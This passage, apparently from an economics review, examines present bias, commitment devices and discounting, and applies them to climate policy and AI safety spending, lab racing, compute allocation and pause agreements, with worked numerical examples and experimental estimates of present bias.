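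A government might therefore drop a safety programme because it expects its successor to drop it, and an outsider could easily mistake this for impatience. The argument holds only if the damage is irreversible, so it fits the publication of a dangerous AI model, which no later government can recall, better than a cut to a testing budget, which the next government can restore.

Gerlagh and Liski (2012), in *Carbon Prices for the Next Thousand Years*, studied how a generation can leave benefits that the next one cannot consume. Money left for grandchildren passes through the children's hands. If the children give the grandchildren half the weight they give themselves, and if utility is logarithmic and savings earn no interest, they will spend two-thirds of what they inherit. It is harder for the children to use up the benefits of reduced emissions, because the damage from a tonne of carbon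 dioxide peaks 60 to 70 years after its release. In a revised version, Gerlagh and Liski (2013) write that the "extreme persistence of climate impacts provides commitment", and that later generations have no reason to undo the effort because they value the climate for the same reason.

| Discount rate on well-being | Share of income saved | Carbon price, euros per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 25% | 8.4 |
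| 2.7% at first, 0.1% in the long term | 25% | 116.9 |
| 0.1% throughout | 30% | 152.4 |

The economies in the first two rows of these 2012 estimates have the same savings rate, but the carbon price is fourteen times higher in the second. We therefore cannot infer from savings data whether a government gives much weight to the distant future.

In Gerlagh and Liski's model, later generations do not offset the benefit of today's emission cuts. This result depends on assuming logarithmic utility and damage proportional to output, which together mean that the children save the same amount however much climate damage the grandchildren will face. *Carbon taxes and climate commitment with non-constant time preference* (Iverson and Karp, 2017) relaxes these assumptions. If damage grows faster than the stock of carbon, a cut today makes the next cut less urgent, and successors emit more. In the published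 version, Iverson and Karp (2021) find that such reactions lower the optimal carbon tax by 45%. Safety research might produce a similar reaction, since a successor who inherits better safeguards might spend less on adding to them.

Iverson and Karp also estimate the value of commitment. Their working paper considers a device that lets one planner fix climate policy for a chosen number of decades. A permanent device is worth about $16 trillion to the first generation, or 2.3% of world output over a decade, compared with 13.3% for having any climate policy at all. A device that lasts a few decades is worth almost nothing, and it must last 160 years to be worth 1% of output. In the published version, being able to commit for a century adds less than 2% to the value of climate policy.

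Short commitments are worth little because the planners' discount rates fall slowly, so each planner barely disagrees with the next. The disagreement grows with the time between planners, but so does the discount on the outcomes they disagree about. For about 150 years the disagreement grows faster than the discount, so each extra decade of commitment is worth more than the one before. Iverson and Karp conclude that the search for a commitment device is probably futile, because a short commitment is worth little and a long one would be very hard to maintain.

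Their result supports the earlier finding that slowly declining discount rates do little to undermine short promises. It does not apply to a government that abruptly discounts everything beyond the current budget year, because planners in this model hold office for a decade and do not discount this way. In the two-government example, binding the successor for one year was worth 9.9, about an eighth of the value of the programme's benefit.

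### Making the right choice cheaper

Harstad worked out how much extra a planner should invest in order to influence later decisions. Let k be the amount invested today and uₜ the well-being of society t years from now. The strategic subsidy is

s* = [Σ D(t) · duₜ/dk] / [Σ D(t) · ∂uₜ/∂k] − 1,

where both sums run over all future years. The lower sum counts the direct effects of the investment, holding later decisions fixed. The upper sum also counts the effects of the later decisions that the investment changes. The result is the percentage that a planner who foresees reversals would add to the investment's future returns to make a naive investor choose the right amount. In the two-government example, the comparable figure is 23.6/13.7 − 1, or 72%.

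Under exponential discounting, the subsidy s* is zero. Tomorrow's planner will choose what today's planner would choose, and a small change from the best choice makes no difference to total well-being (the envelope theorem). Slightly changing the later decision therefore gains nothing, and the two sums are equal. If the discount rate falls with distance in time, tomorrow's planner stops spending while a little more would still be worthwhile from today's point of view. An investment that makes the later spending cheaper then has an extra benefit, so s* is positive. If the investment makes the later spending more expensive, s* is negative and today's planner should tax it.

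Harstad then considered a chain of investments. Basic research makes it cheaper to develop wind turbines, better turbines make it cheaper to build wind farms, and wind farms make it cheaper to cut emissions. In the simplest version, each unit of progress at one stage adds a unit at the next, and the subsidy at stage n, counting back from the final action, is

sₙ* = δₙ/δ₁ − 1,

where δₙ = D(n)/D(n − 1) is the weight on step n relative to the step before. For the discount curves used earlier, the formula gives these subsidies:

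| Stage | Constant rate | Beta-delta, β = 0.7 | Hyperbolic, a = 0.1, steps of one year | Hyperbolic, a = 0.1, steps of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cutting emissions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Building wind farms | 0 | 43% | 0.8% | 33% |
| 3. Developing turbines | 0 | 43% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 4. Basic research | 0 | 43% | 2.1% | 60% |

Under hyperbolic discounting, the subsidy is larger for stages further from the final action, which is why Harstad favours basic research. Under beta-delta discounting, the subsidy is the same at every stage before the last. A beta-delta planner disagrees with the next planner only about how much the next planner should spend. Both use δ to compare any two later years, so they agree about what later planners should do, and influencing more of the later steps brings no further gain. The case for favouring basic research over installation therefore holds only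 if the discount rate keeps falling with distance into the future, and it is weak when the steps are only a year apart.

Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, adds that the subsidy should be larger for technology that takes longer to mature. He also finds that time inconsistency can justify subsidies about as large as those justified by benefits to outsiders. Both problems affect AI safety research, and Harstad finds that each makes the other worse.

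If an AI developer has promised to test every new model before releasing it, an automated test that takes two days instead of two months makes that promise easier to keep for whoever is in charge when a rival is about to launch. Harstad's argument supports spending more on such tools than their direct savings justify. It gives little support for safety research that does not make the promise easier to keep, however valuable that research may be for other reasons.

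The argument can also run the other way, because safety research sometimes makes AI systems more capable. A more capable model earns more, so the developer gives up more revenue while the tests run. For example, a testing programme might cost 100, including lost revenue, and return 180 ten years later. On the day testing is due to start, a beta-delta developer values that return at 103 and narrowly goes ahead. If earlier safety research had cut the direct cost of testing by 20 but raised the lost revenue by 25, the total cost would be 105, and the developer would cancel, breaking a promise it would have kept without the research.

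In Harstad's terms, this research is brown capital, meaning investment, such as drilling equipment, that makes it more expensive to cut pollution later. He advises taxing brown capital. He also advises taxing adaptation, such as crops that can withstand climate change, because a better-protected successor has less reason to cut emissions. For AI, the counterpart would be defences that limit the damage from misuse. They may well be worth building for their direct benefits, but they weaken a successor's reasons for restraint.

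With basic research, the type of discounting matters again. A beta-delta planner should subsidise research that leads to more brown capital, because the next planner will invest too little in capital of any kind and will weigh its later harm just as today's planner would. If the discount rate falls steadily instead, the harm can outweigh the benefit of correcting that underinvestment, and the planner should then tax the research. Harstad's model also has no uncertainty, so today's planner knows which tools will still be useful when the decision comes, which someone choosing between AI safety projects cannot count on knowing.

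### The fear of losing office

A government can behave like a present-biased person even if every politician and voter discounts at a constant rate. The reason is that a party values public money more when it decides how to spend it. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, show that the chance of losing office then produces beta-delta discounting, with

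β = [b − (1 − p)Δ]/b.

Here b is the ruling party's loss from using up some of the budget, Δ is how much smaller that loss would be if its rivals were in power, and p is its chance of being in power at any later date. If p is one half and Δ is 60% of b, β is 0.7. A party that is certain to stay in office has a β of 1.

In this model β applies to future spending but not to future environmental harm, which hurts the party whether or not it is in power. In the safety programme example, the government will therefore approve, a year in advance, any programme that returns more than 86 for an outlay of 100, because it may have lost office by then and the money would be its rivals' to spend. When the payment falls due, whoever is in office requires a return of 122. The beta-delta agency's thresholds were 122 and 175, so the gap is proportionally the same. But 122 is also what a government with no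 fear of losing office would require. The bias is therefore in the advance approval, which was too generous, and a government that later cancels the programme is applying the sounder standard.

*Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) traces this line of argument to work on public debt by Persson and Svensson (1989) and Alesina and Tabellini (1990). In those models, a government borrows to constrain a successor with different preferences. In Alesina and Tabellini's version, the budget balances if the median voter will stay the same. If a different median voter is about to take over, the current one may prefer to borrow and spend while they can still choose what the money is spent on, and greater polarisation leads to more debt.

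Elections and personal impatience can produce the same policy reversals, but political conditions might help us tell which was the cause. If elections are responsible, governments should break fewer promises when they feel secure in office or when the opposition shares their priorities. Personal impatience should not depend on either condition.

A government that fears losing power can also use Harstad's method of investing in technology that will influence its successor. Behmer (2023) studied a green party in this position. The party's best subsidy for clean energy depends on its discount factor, the cost of the energy, how polarised the parties are, and how much building more now leads others to build less later. This last reaction also weakened the carbon tax in Iverson and Karp's model.

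A treaty is another way to bind successors, and the wish to do so can attract more members. In the standard model of a binding environmental treaty, at most three countries join, because each would rather benefit from the others' efforts. Harstad and Kessler find that with present bias the largest possible number is

m = 2 + √[1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²],

rounded down, where γ is the harm that a country's emissions do at home and ε the harm they do to each other country. With β at 0.7, nine countries will join if the harm abroad is a tenth of the harm at home. If the harm is the same everywhere, the number is still three. A catastrophe caused by AI might well harm all countries alike, so the wish to bind one's successors is unlikely to do much for a treaty to prevent it. And where members must enforce a treaty by threatening to retaliate, strong present bias makes them more likely to defect, because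 the punishment comes later.

### Helping voters to break their own commitments

Bisin and colleagues show that a government can also undo commitments that its citizens have made. The voters in their model are present-biased and know it. Suppose each has 100 to spend over two years and locks half of it in an account until the second year. With β at 0.7, logarithmic utility and no interest, each would rather spend 59 once the first year arrives. They cannot open the account, but a candidate can win their votes by offering each a cash payment of 9, financed by public debt that next year's taxes will repay. The payment has the same effect as withdrawing 9 from the account.

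Voters who expect this lock up more in advance, which makes them want a larger payment later. If the law limits public debt to less than 50 per voter, they can still offset it by locking up more. Above that level, they run out of money to lock up and can no longer offset the debt. No voter can prevent this by saving differently, because one person's account does not affect an election. Bisin and colleagues see this as a reason for balanced-budget rules in constitutions. They also find that, under fairly mild conditions, voters would be better off without locked accounts, because then the government would have no reason to borrow.

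A protected fund for AI safety research has a similar weakness. Even if a later government cannot withdraw money from the fund, it can cut the ordinary research budget by the same amount, or borrow now and repay the debt with what the fund will save it later. The model therefore suggests that a commitment device should cover both total spending on its purpose and any new borrowing.

### When commitment does harm

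Binding a successor makes it harder for them to respond if circumstances change. Bisin and colleagues describe two studies of this trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) looked for the best set of budgets to allow a decision-maker who is prone to temptation but whose needs vary unpredictably. Halac and Yared (2014) applied the approach to governments that are biased towards immediate spending and whose changes in need tend to persist.

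Suppose an emergency next year might make money so scarce that spending 100 would hurt as much as spending 160 normally does. Judged a year ahead, binding the successor to the safety programme that costs 100 and returns 140 is worth 9.9 if there is no emergency and −31.3 if there is one, so binding is worthwhile only if the chance of an emergency is below 24%.

An exit penalty works better than an unbreakable rule, provided somebody has the right to collect it. If cancelling costs 30, the successor will run the programme in a normal year, because running it means a loss of only 19.9. In an emergency, paying the penalty is as bad as losing 48 in a normal year, but running the programme would mean a loss of 79.9, so the successor pays and cancels. The successor gains nothing by inventing an emergency, because the penalty is the same whether or not the emergency is real.

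Commitment can also do harm when the decision-maker is undoubtedly present-biased. Li, Wong and Zhao (2026), in *Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World*, modelled households that face unpredictable climate shocks. A device that restrains their present-biased spending benefits households that are willing to shift consumption between periods, because it curbs their splurging. It harms households that strongly dislike changes in their consumption, because they need the flexibility to cope with the shocks. Capital that is costly to adjust already restrains spending to some extent, as a commitment device would. Li and colleagues also found that present bias affects how much a carbon tax and investment subsidy improve welfare but hardly changes their best levels, whereas a small change in the long-run discount rate alters those levels drastically.

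## Models of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

The safety programme in the earlier examples cost 100 and returned 140, but those numbers were invented. Economists have begun to estimate what safety spending might return. Their models show where discounting affects the amount and timing of spending, and how far it explains broken promises.

### Spending to protect people already alive

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats AI as a danger that society faces once, about ten years from now. Until then, people can spend part of their income on lowering the chance of extinction. They choose the spending x that maximises

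u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] · D · V.

Here y is income, u(y − x) is the well-being people get from what they consume in the meantime, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction. V is the well-being they can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive, and D is the discount factor for the wait. Jones sets D at 0.99 a year, which is 0.904 over ten years. The best share of income to spend, s, then satisfies

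s/(1 − s) = E · δ · L,

where E is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and L is the discounted value of a remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an E of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's full calculation assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is high because an American who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than GDP per head of about $85,000. By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality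 risk was about 0.3%.

The first six rows of the table are Jones's. The last two come from solving the same equation with different discounting.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Danger 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
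| Discount rate of 7% during the ten-year wait | 9.6% |
| Present bias, β = 0.7 | 12.0% |

The baseline gives no weight to anyone not yet born. Counting one future generation, as large as today's population and with full lives ahead, nearly doubles the recommended share. Concern for future generations therefore strengthens the case for safety spending, but the case doesn't depend on it. In climate policy, by contrast, most of the benefit goes to people not yet alive.

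The weakest inputs are the size of the risk and how much spending reduces it, since nobody has measured either. Jones ran ten million simulations with a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%, and varied the other main inputs too. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that AI risk is more speculative than Covid, where deaths were visible and the cost of preventing them was well defined. He compares AI risk with climate change, on which the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also objects that Jones's model is static, while people learn about the danger as they adopt the technology.

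People in Jones's model decide only once, so they have no chance to break a promise. Suppose instead that a government with a β of 0.7 promises the full 15.8% before the decade begins, then decides again as it spends the money. By then β no longer applies to the cost, and the government spends 12.0%. Present bias cuts the promised spending by about a quarter, not to zero, because the government can choose any amount. It would abandon the promised spending entirely only if the first dollar returned between 1 and 1.43 dollars' worth of benefit. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar returns 4.2.

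### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

Jones's government spends more when the danger is greater. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the opposite can happen. They consider a family line in which a birth replaces every death, and whose members care as much about their descendants' consumption as about their own. An individual death does not make such a family impatient, since somebody else will be there to enjoy the savings. Extinction does, because nobody will be. If the chance of extinction is M in every year, the family gives well-being t years from now the weight

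(1 − M)^t.

People who come to believe that extinction is more likely will discount the future more. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the threat grows.

The argument is sound for an investment that does not affect M, such as a railway. If M rises from 1% to 5%, the weight on a benefit twenty years away falls from 0.82 to 0.36. But safety spending is meant to lower M, and Growiec and Prettner accept that their logic fails if people believe the spending will do so.

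To see how far the exception goes, suppose well-being is 1 in every year and people also discount at a rate r for other reasons. The whole future is then worth 1/(r + M), and halving M permanently is worth

1/(r + M/2) − 1/(r + M).

With a discount rate r of 1%, halving a yearly risk M of 0.1% is worth 4.3 years of well-being. Halving a risk of 1% is worth 16.7 years, a risk of 5% is worth 11.9, and a risk of 10% is worth 7.6. The incentive to halve the risk grows until M is slightly above r, then shrinks because humanity would probably not survive long even at half the risk.

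The paradox therefore holds for a large danger that returns every year, but not for a danger that passes. In Jones's model, people who survive the decade have the rest of their lives ahead of them, so doubling the risk raises the best share of spending from 15.8% to 23.2%. Which case AI resembles depends on whether the first very capable systems, if people keep control of them, make later ones safer.

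Even where the paradox holds, it does not make a government time-inconsistent. A government that cuts its safety budget because it has become more pessimistic is responding to new information, even if the response is unfortunate.

### Growth, interest rates and bad times

Expecting AI to speed up economic growth can also make people discount the future more. In the Ramsey formula, r = u + ηg, the discount rate r rises with consumption growth g. Jones's assumptions correspond to a u of about 1% and an η of 2. At 2% growth, the discount rate is 5%, and 100 dollars due in ten years are worth 61 dollars today. If AI raised growth to 10%, the discount rate would be 21%, and they would be worth 15 dollars.

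People who expect an economic boom or extinction have less reason to save, so either expectation should raise real interest rates. A finance ministry that took its discount rate from the market would then discount the benefits of AI safety more heavily because investors expected AI to be powerful.

Discounting the benefits of reducing AI risk more heavily because of economic growth would be a mistake. Growth reduces the value of an extra dollar of consumption, but the main benefit in Jones's model is survival, and a life is worth more dollars when people are richer. Jones therefore discounts survivors' well-being only by a factor of 0.99 a year, and notes that AI-driven growth would make survival more valuable.

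The other reason applies to disasters that people live through. Safety spending pays off when things have gone badly, and an extra dollar is worth more to people who have become poorer. Suppose there is a 95% chance that ten years of 10% growth will multiply consumption by 2.6, and a 5% chance that an AI disaster will halve it. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth 0.15 of today's dollar in the boom and 4 in the disaster. After adjusting for probability and u, a project that pays 100 only in the boom is worth 12.8 today, while one that pays 100 only in the disaster is worth 18.1, although the disaster is nineteen times less likely. An official who discounted both projects at 21% would badly undervalue the second.

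In 2024, Jones studied how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for 10% growth, and the answer also depends heavily on η. In a talk the following year, Jones reported an acceptable risk of 33% when η is 1 and of 2% or less when η is 2 or 3, because richer people gain little from more consumption. If AI also halved death rates, even people with an η of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. A high η thus makes people discount ordinary future income heavily and unwilling to risk their lives for it.

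### How soon the benefit arrives

Discounting has little effect on a benefit that arrives soon, and forecasters now expect the dangerous period to be close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The next update shortened the group's forecasts slightly. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. On these forecasts, much of the benefit of today's safety work will come within about three years.

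The table shows how much two changes in discounting would reduce the present value of a benefit. The first raises the yearly rate from 2% to 7%, with continuous compounding. The second adds a β of 0.7.

| Benefit arrives in | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate raised from 2% to 7% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 39% | 92% |
| β of 0.7 added | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

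Over horizons of up to about seven years, present bias matters more than whether the long-run discount rate is low or high. For anyone worried that institutions will neglect AI safety, official discount rates are therefore a smaller concern than how ministers and executives treat costs that fall in the current budget.

This comparison assumes that the benefit has a fixed size when it arrives, like Jones's $10 million per life. If officials instead value each of the next forty years of life separately, starting from a catastrophe averted in year three, the higher rate cuts the total by 58%. The long-run rate can therefore greatly affect how much an institution is willing to promise. If that rate is constant, it does not affect whether the institution keeps the promise.

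Forecasts also change while a spending commitment is in force. In Jones's model, the optimal yearly share rises from 10.2% to 16.9% if the danger is five years away rather than twenty. A government that promised a fixed budget in 2024 could reasonably have raised or lowered it since, as forecasters changed their minds.

### Dividing a developer's computing power

A developer also has to decide what to give up for safety, and when. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI laboratory that divides its computing power (compute) between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research produces stronger models, which speed up later research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research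 and 45% into serving customers. The lab takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts, and its total compute doubles every six months.

A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over those 18 months, and no stage of capability may be delayed by more than a year.

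| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% for safety | 75% |
| Constant 14.8% for safety | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about the first year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Share lowered in up to twelve steps | 51.0% |

All three safety policies take the extra compute from customers and leave capability research at 50%. Under the last policy, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5% about three months before the end. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, this policy lowers it to 14%. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point at this budget.

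The knowledge gained from early safety work protects against almost all of the hazard still to come, and the work takes less away from customers because the lab has less compute and weaker models at the start. Discounting is a reason to delay, but Gan uses a rate of 3% a year, or 0.25% a month, and the growth of compute alone outweighs discounting until the rate passes 5.8% a month.

Present bias, which Gan does not model, would do more damage here. The best schedule puts the largest sacrifice in the first months, which a present-biased lab would most like to postpone. A lab that always plans to start next month would miss the period when safety research is cheapest and protects the most.

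A promise of a fixed share, like the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023, is simple to state. But in Gan's model, a constant share leaves the risk 6.7 points higher than the best schedule that costs customers the same.

Gan also asked how much a regulator loses by fixing a share before knowing how well safety research works. He tested 13 possible technologies, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. In the ten where safety work does not also advance capability, the regulator's fixed share is within 0.15 points of the best constant share it could have chosen with full knowledge. The regulator can work out in advance what any share will cost customers, and the ranking of the shares with an acceptable cost barely changes with the technology.

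If safety research advances capability, the loss can reach 5.9 points. A given safety share then delays the lab less and costs customers less, so an informed regulator would have used the saving for more safety research. Knowing in advance whether safety and capability research overlap is therefore worth more than knowing how productive safety research is.

At least in this model, Strotz's warning about keeping options open thus applies less strongly to a fixed safety share than one might expect. Committing early loses little, but even the best fixed share can leave a 99% probability of catastrophe if danger continues after the 18 months.

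Gan did not estimate any of these probabilities from data. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement. So is the 40% it would fall to after a one-year pause, which Gan used to set the productivity of safety research. The case for spending early does not depend on the exact figures, but it does require that all or most of the danger fall within the 18 months and that safety research not become much more productive as models improve.

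### Rivalry and discounting

The lab in that model has no rivals who respond to it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds some. Three labs choose how fast to develop, a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

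Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, the sum is 8.3% a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 points, and another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

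If the labs chose one speed together, they would accept the delay whenever it lowered the hazard by 0.25%. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%. A coordinated industry would choose the racing pace out of impatience alone only if it discounted at about 100% a year. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold even if every lab were time-consistent, because each lab would gain by speeding up from the slow pace.

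The split between rivalry and discounting is less certain than it looks. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and chose κ to match, so anything else that makes labs hurry, including present bias, would appear in the model as rivalry. The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first, but 39% if he first makes each lab count all of its own hazard. It is safer to conclude only that ordinary discounting cannot explain a race this fast.

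*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves. In its model, two firms can race or pause while safety improves at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. The firms always race if the hazard is low, and racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or staying level with safety can be an equilibrium. Whether the firms keep a pledge to stay level might then depend on what each expects of the other, as in Karp and Tsur's model of successive governments.

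Lower discount rates make pacing easier to sustain, because a disaster would end future profits, which patient firms value more. But if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, pacing becomes harder at any discount rate, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. They add that commitment devices improve welfare in some circumstances.

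A promise can also become harder to keep simply because time passes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay for inspections to catch cheating. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would catch up sooner, and the other would have less time to respond. In the main example, the lagging country could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause but in under 6 months two years later. Deterring it from cheating takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months.

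These leaders drop their promise because the temptation to cheat has grown too strong, and they could have predicted when that would happen. Their preferences have not changed, though outsiders could easily mistake this for a preference reversal, since the same leaders made the promise and no surprising news led them to drop it. Cheaper inspections would keep such leaders in the agreement, whereas present-biased leaders might still want to put off the costs.

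A regulator may break a promise because it was impossible to keep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. In Gan's example, without further safety research, the final model would be 57 times more dangerous than the risk limit allows. Halving the danger takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the lab needs at least 17 months of such work. The delay limit gives it 30 months for safety and everything else. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A regulator who makes them today doesn't know whether safety research will be productive enough, and will have to break one if it isn't.

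## Experiments with individuals, groups, voters and politicians

The earlier examples assumed a β of 0.7. Harstad applies such models to governments partly on the grounds that policy makers are as impatient as other people and answer to impatient voters, and these claims also need evidence. Researchers have tested how individuals, pairs of colleagues, legislators and voters make trade-offs between the present and the future. For money, they find a weaker present bias than a β of 0.7 implies. Voters seem to be put off more by doubt that future benefits will arrive than by having to wait for them.

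### How strong present bias is

In one popular design, a participant divides a budget between an earlier and a later date. Researchers vary the interest earned on the later share and whether the earlier date is today or weeks away. A participant who favours the earlier date more strongly when it is today has a β below 1. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this design. Nearly all the studies offered real rewards, and the two dates were typically about a month apart. The average β was 0.98 or 0.99 for money and 0.88 or 0.91 for tedious work, depending on the method used to account for studies that contributed several estimates.

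These averages may exaggerate the bias. Economists expect β to be below 1, so researchers who find a β above 1 may distrust the result and not publish it. Without such selection, imprecise studies would find the same present bias on average as precise ones, but they find more. Imai and colleagues corrected for this in several ways and concluded that β is close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. One method, which estimates what a study with no error would find, gave 0.99 for effort, which would mean almost no bias. The effort figures come from only 24 estimates in nine studies.

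Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) found more present bias in a newer and larger survey, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which pooled 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for things people consume.

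A year ahead, the safety agency approved any return above 122 on an outlay of 100. What it would require on the day depends on β:

| Estimate | β | Return required on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, money | about 0.99 | 124 |
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.938 | 130 |
| Imai and colleagues, effort | 0.90 to 0.93 | 132 to 136 |
| Cheung and colleagues, rewards other than money | 0.750 | 163 |
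| The agency in the earlier examples | 0.7 | 175 |

With either estimate for money, the agency would break very few of its promises. With a β of 0.938, present bias matters more than a rise in the yearly discount rate from 2% to 7% only for benefits that arrive within about fifteen months, rather than within seven years.

It is not obvious which estimate suits an institution. People probably show little present bias about money because those with savings can spend now and replace the money when a later payment arrives. A finance ministry that can borrow is in a similar position. A safety team cannot borrow next year's working hours, and a developer whose processors are all busy cannot easily borrow next year's processor time. Present bias therefore probably threatens promises of staff and computing power more than promises of money.

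### Do people see it coming?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) and Fedyk (2024) paid people to do tedious work on several dates and asked them to predict how much they would choose to do. In both experiments, people did less than they had predicted. Fedyk's participants predicted other people's present bias better than their own, so officials may find it easier to imagine a successor dropping a programme than to imagine dropping it themselves.

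Both experiments assumed that people are equally biased about work and money. A later version, which 115 people completed online over three days, separated the two biases by paying everyone on the third day. For work, β was between 0.70 and 0.79, but participants' predictions implied a β between 0.80 and 0.88. They expected to put off 3.09 tasks on average, about three quarters of the 4.17 they actually put off. For money, the average participant showed no clear bias.

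An agency with a β of 0.75 that believed its β was 0.84 would expect to require a return of 146 when the day came, but would actually require 163. It would take precautions to protect some programmes and unexpectedly cancel others. Carrera and colleagues (2022) found that making people more aware of their own bias can reduce their demand for commitment devices, which weakens the idea that this demand is clear evidence of such awareness.

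### Deciding for a group, and in one

Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies that a planner who adds up the well-being of people with different discount rates will be present-biased. Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people choose this way in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*. They asked laboratory subjects to act as planners and choose one stream of consumption for a group to share. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were only adding up the members' well-being, while the rest also cared about how it was distributed.

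Because the theorem uses the strict definition of consistency that Millner and Heal criticised, the 2% is not the share of people who can stick to a plan.

Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits, a normal part of their job, between a day one week away and a day two weeks away. Each worker decided alone and also in a randomly formed pair, at 15 different exchange rates. At a rate of 0.8, for example, each extra visit on the first day removed 0.8 of a visit from the second. The workers decided again a week later, on the first of the two days. They knew that one of their 30 decisions would determine their actual work.

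When the choice was immediate, individuals allocated about 9% fewer visits to the first day than they had a week before, and pairs allocated 13% fewer. A pair's bias mostly followed that of its more present-biased member. Earlier studies had found groups to be less biased than individuals, but those studies used money and often studied couples, who may have chosen each other partly for similar patience.

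The workers may have learned during the week that the visits would be more tiring than they expected, which is the kind of explanation Strack and Taubinsky warn about and could account for some of the 9%. This is less likely to explain the gap between individuals and pairs, since the same workers made both kinds of decision. If the result holds for larger groups, a committee will not reliably correct its members' impatience, and one very impatient person may have a lot of influence.

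### Legislators

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave hypothetical decisions to serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and the same decisions to citizens. In one task, respondents could build a community centre in six months with a guaranteed $10 million, or wait two years for a larger sum of between $11 million and $25 million. The article's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives the average sum for which each group would wait:

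| | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | $14.03 million | $14.03 million |
| Canada | $13.81 million | $14.85 million |
| Israel | $16.64 million | $15.80 million |
| All three | $14.31 million | $14.63 million |

Legislators were slightly more patient than citizens overall, but the difference is well within the margin of error. In Canada they were more patient than citizens, and in Israel they were less patient. The averages exclude the 89 of 300 legislators and the half of citizens who gave inconsistent answers.

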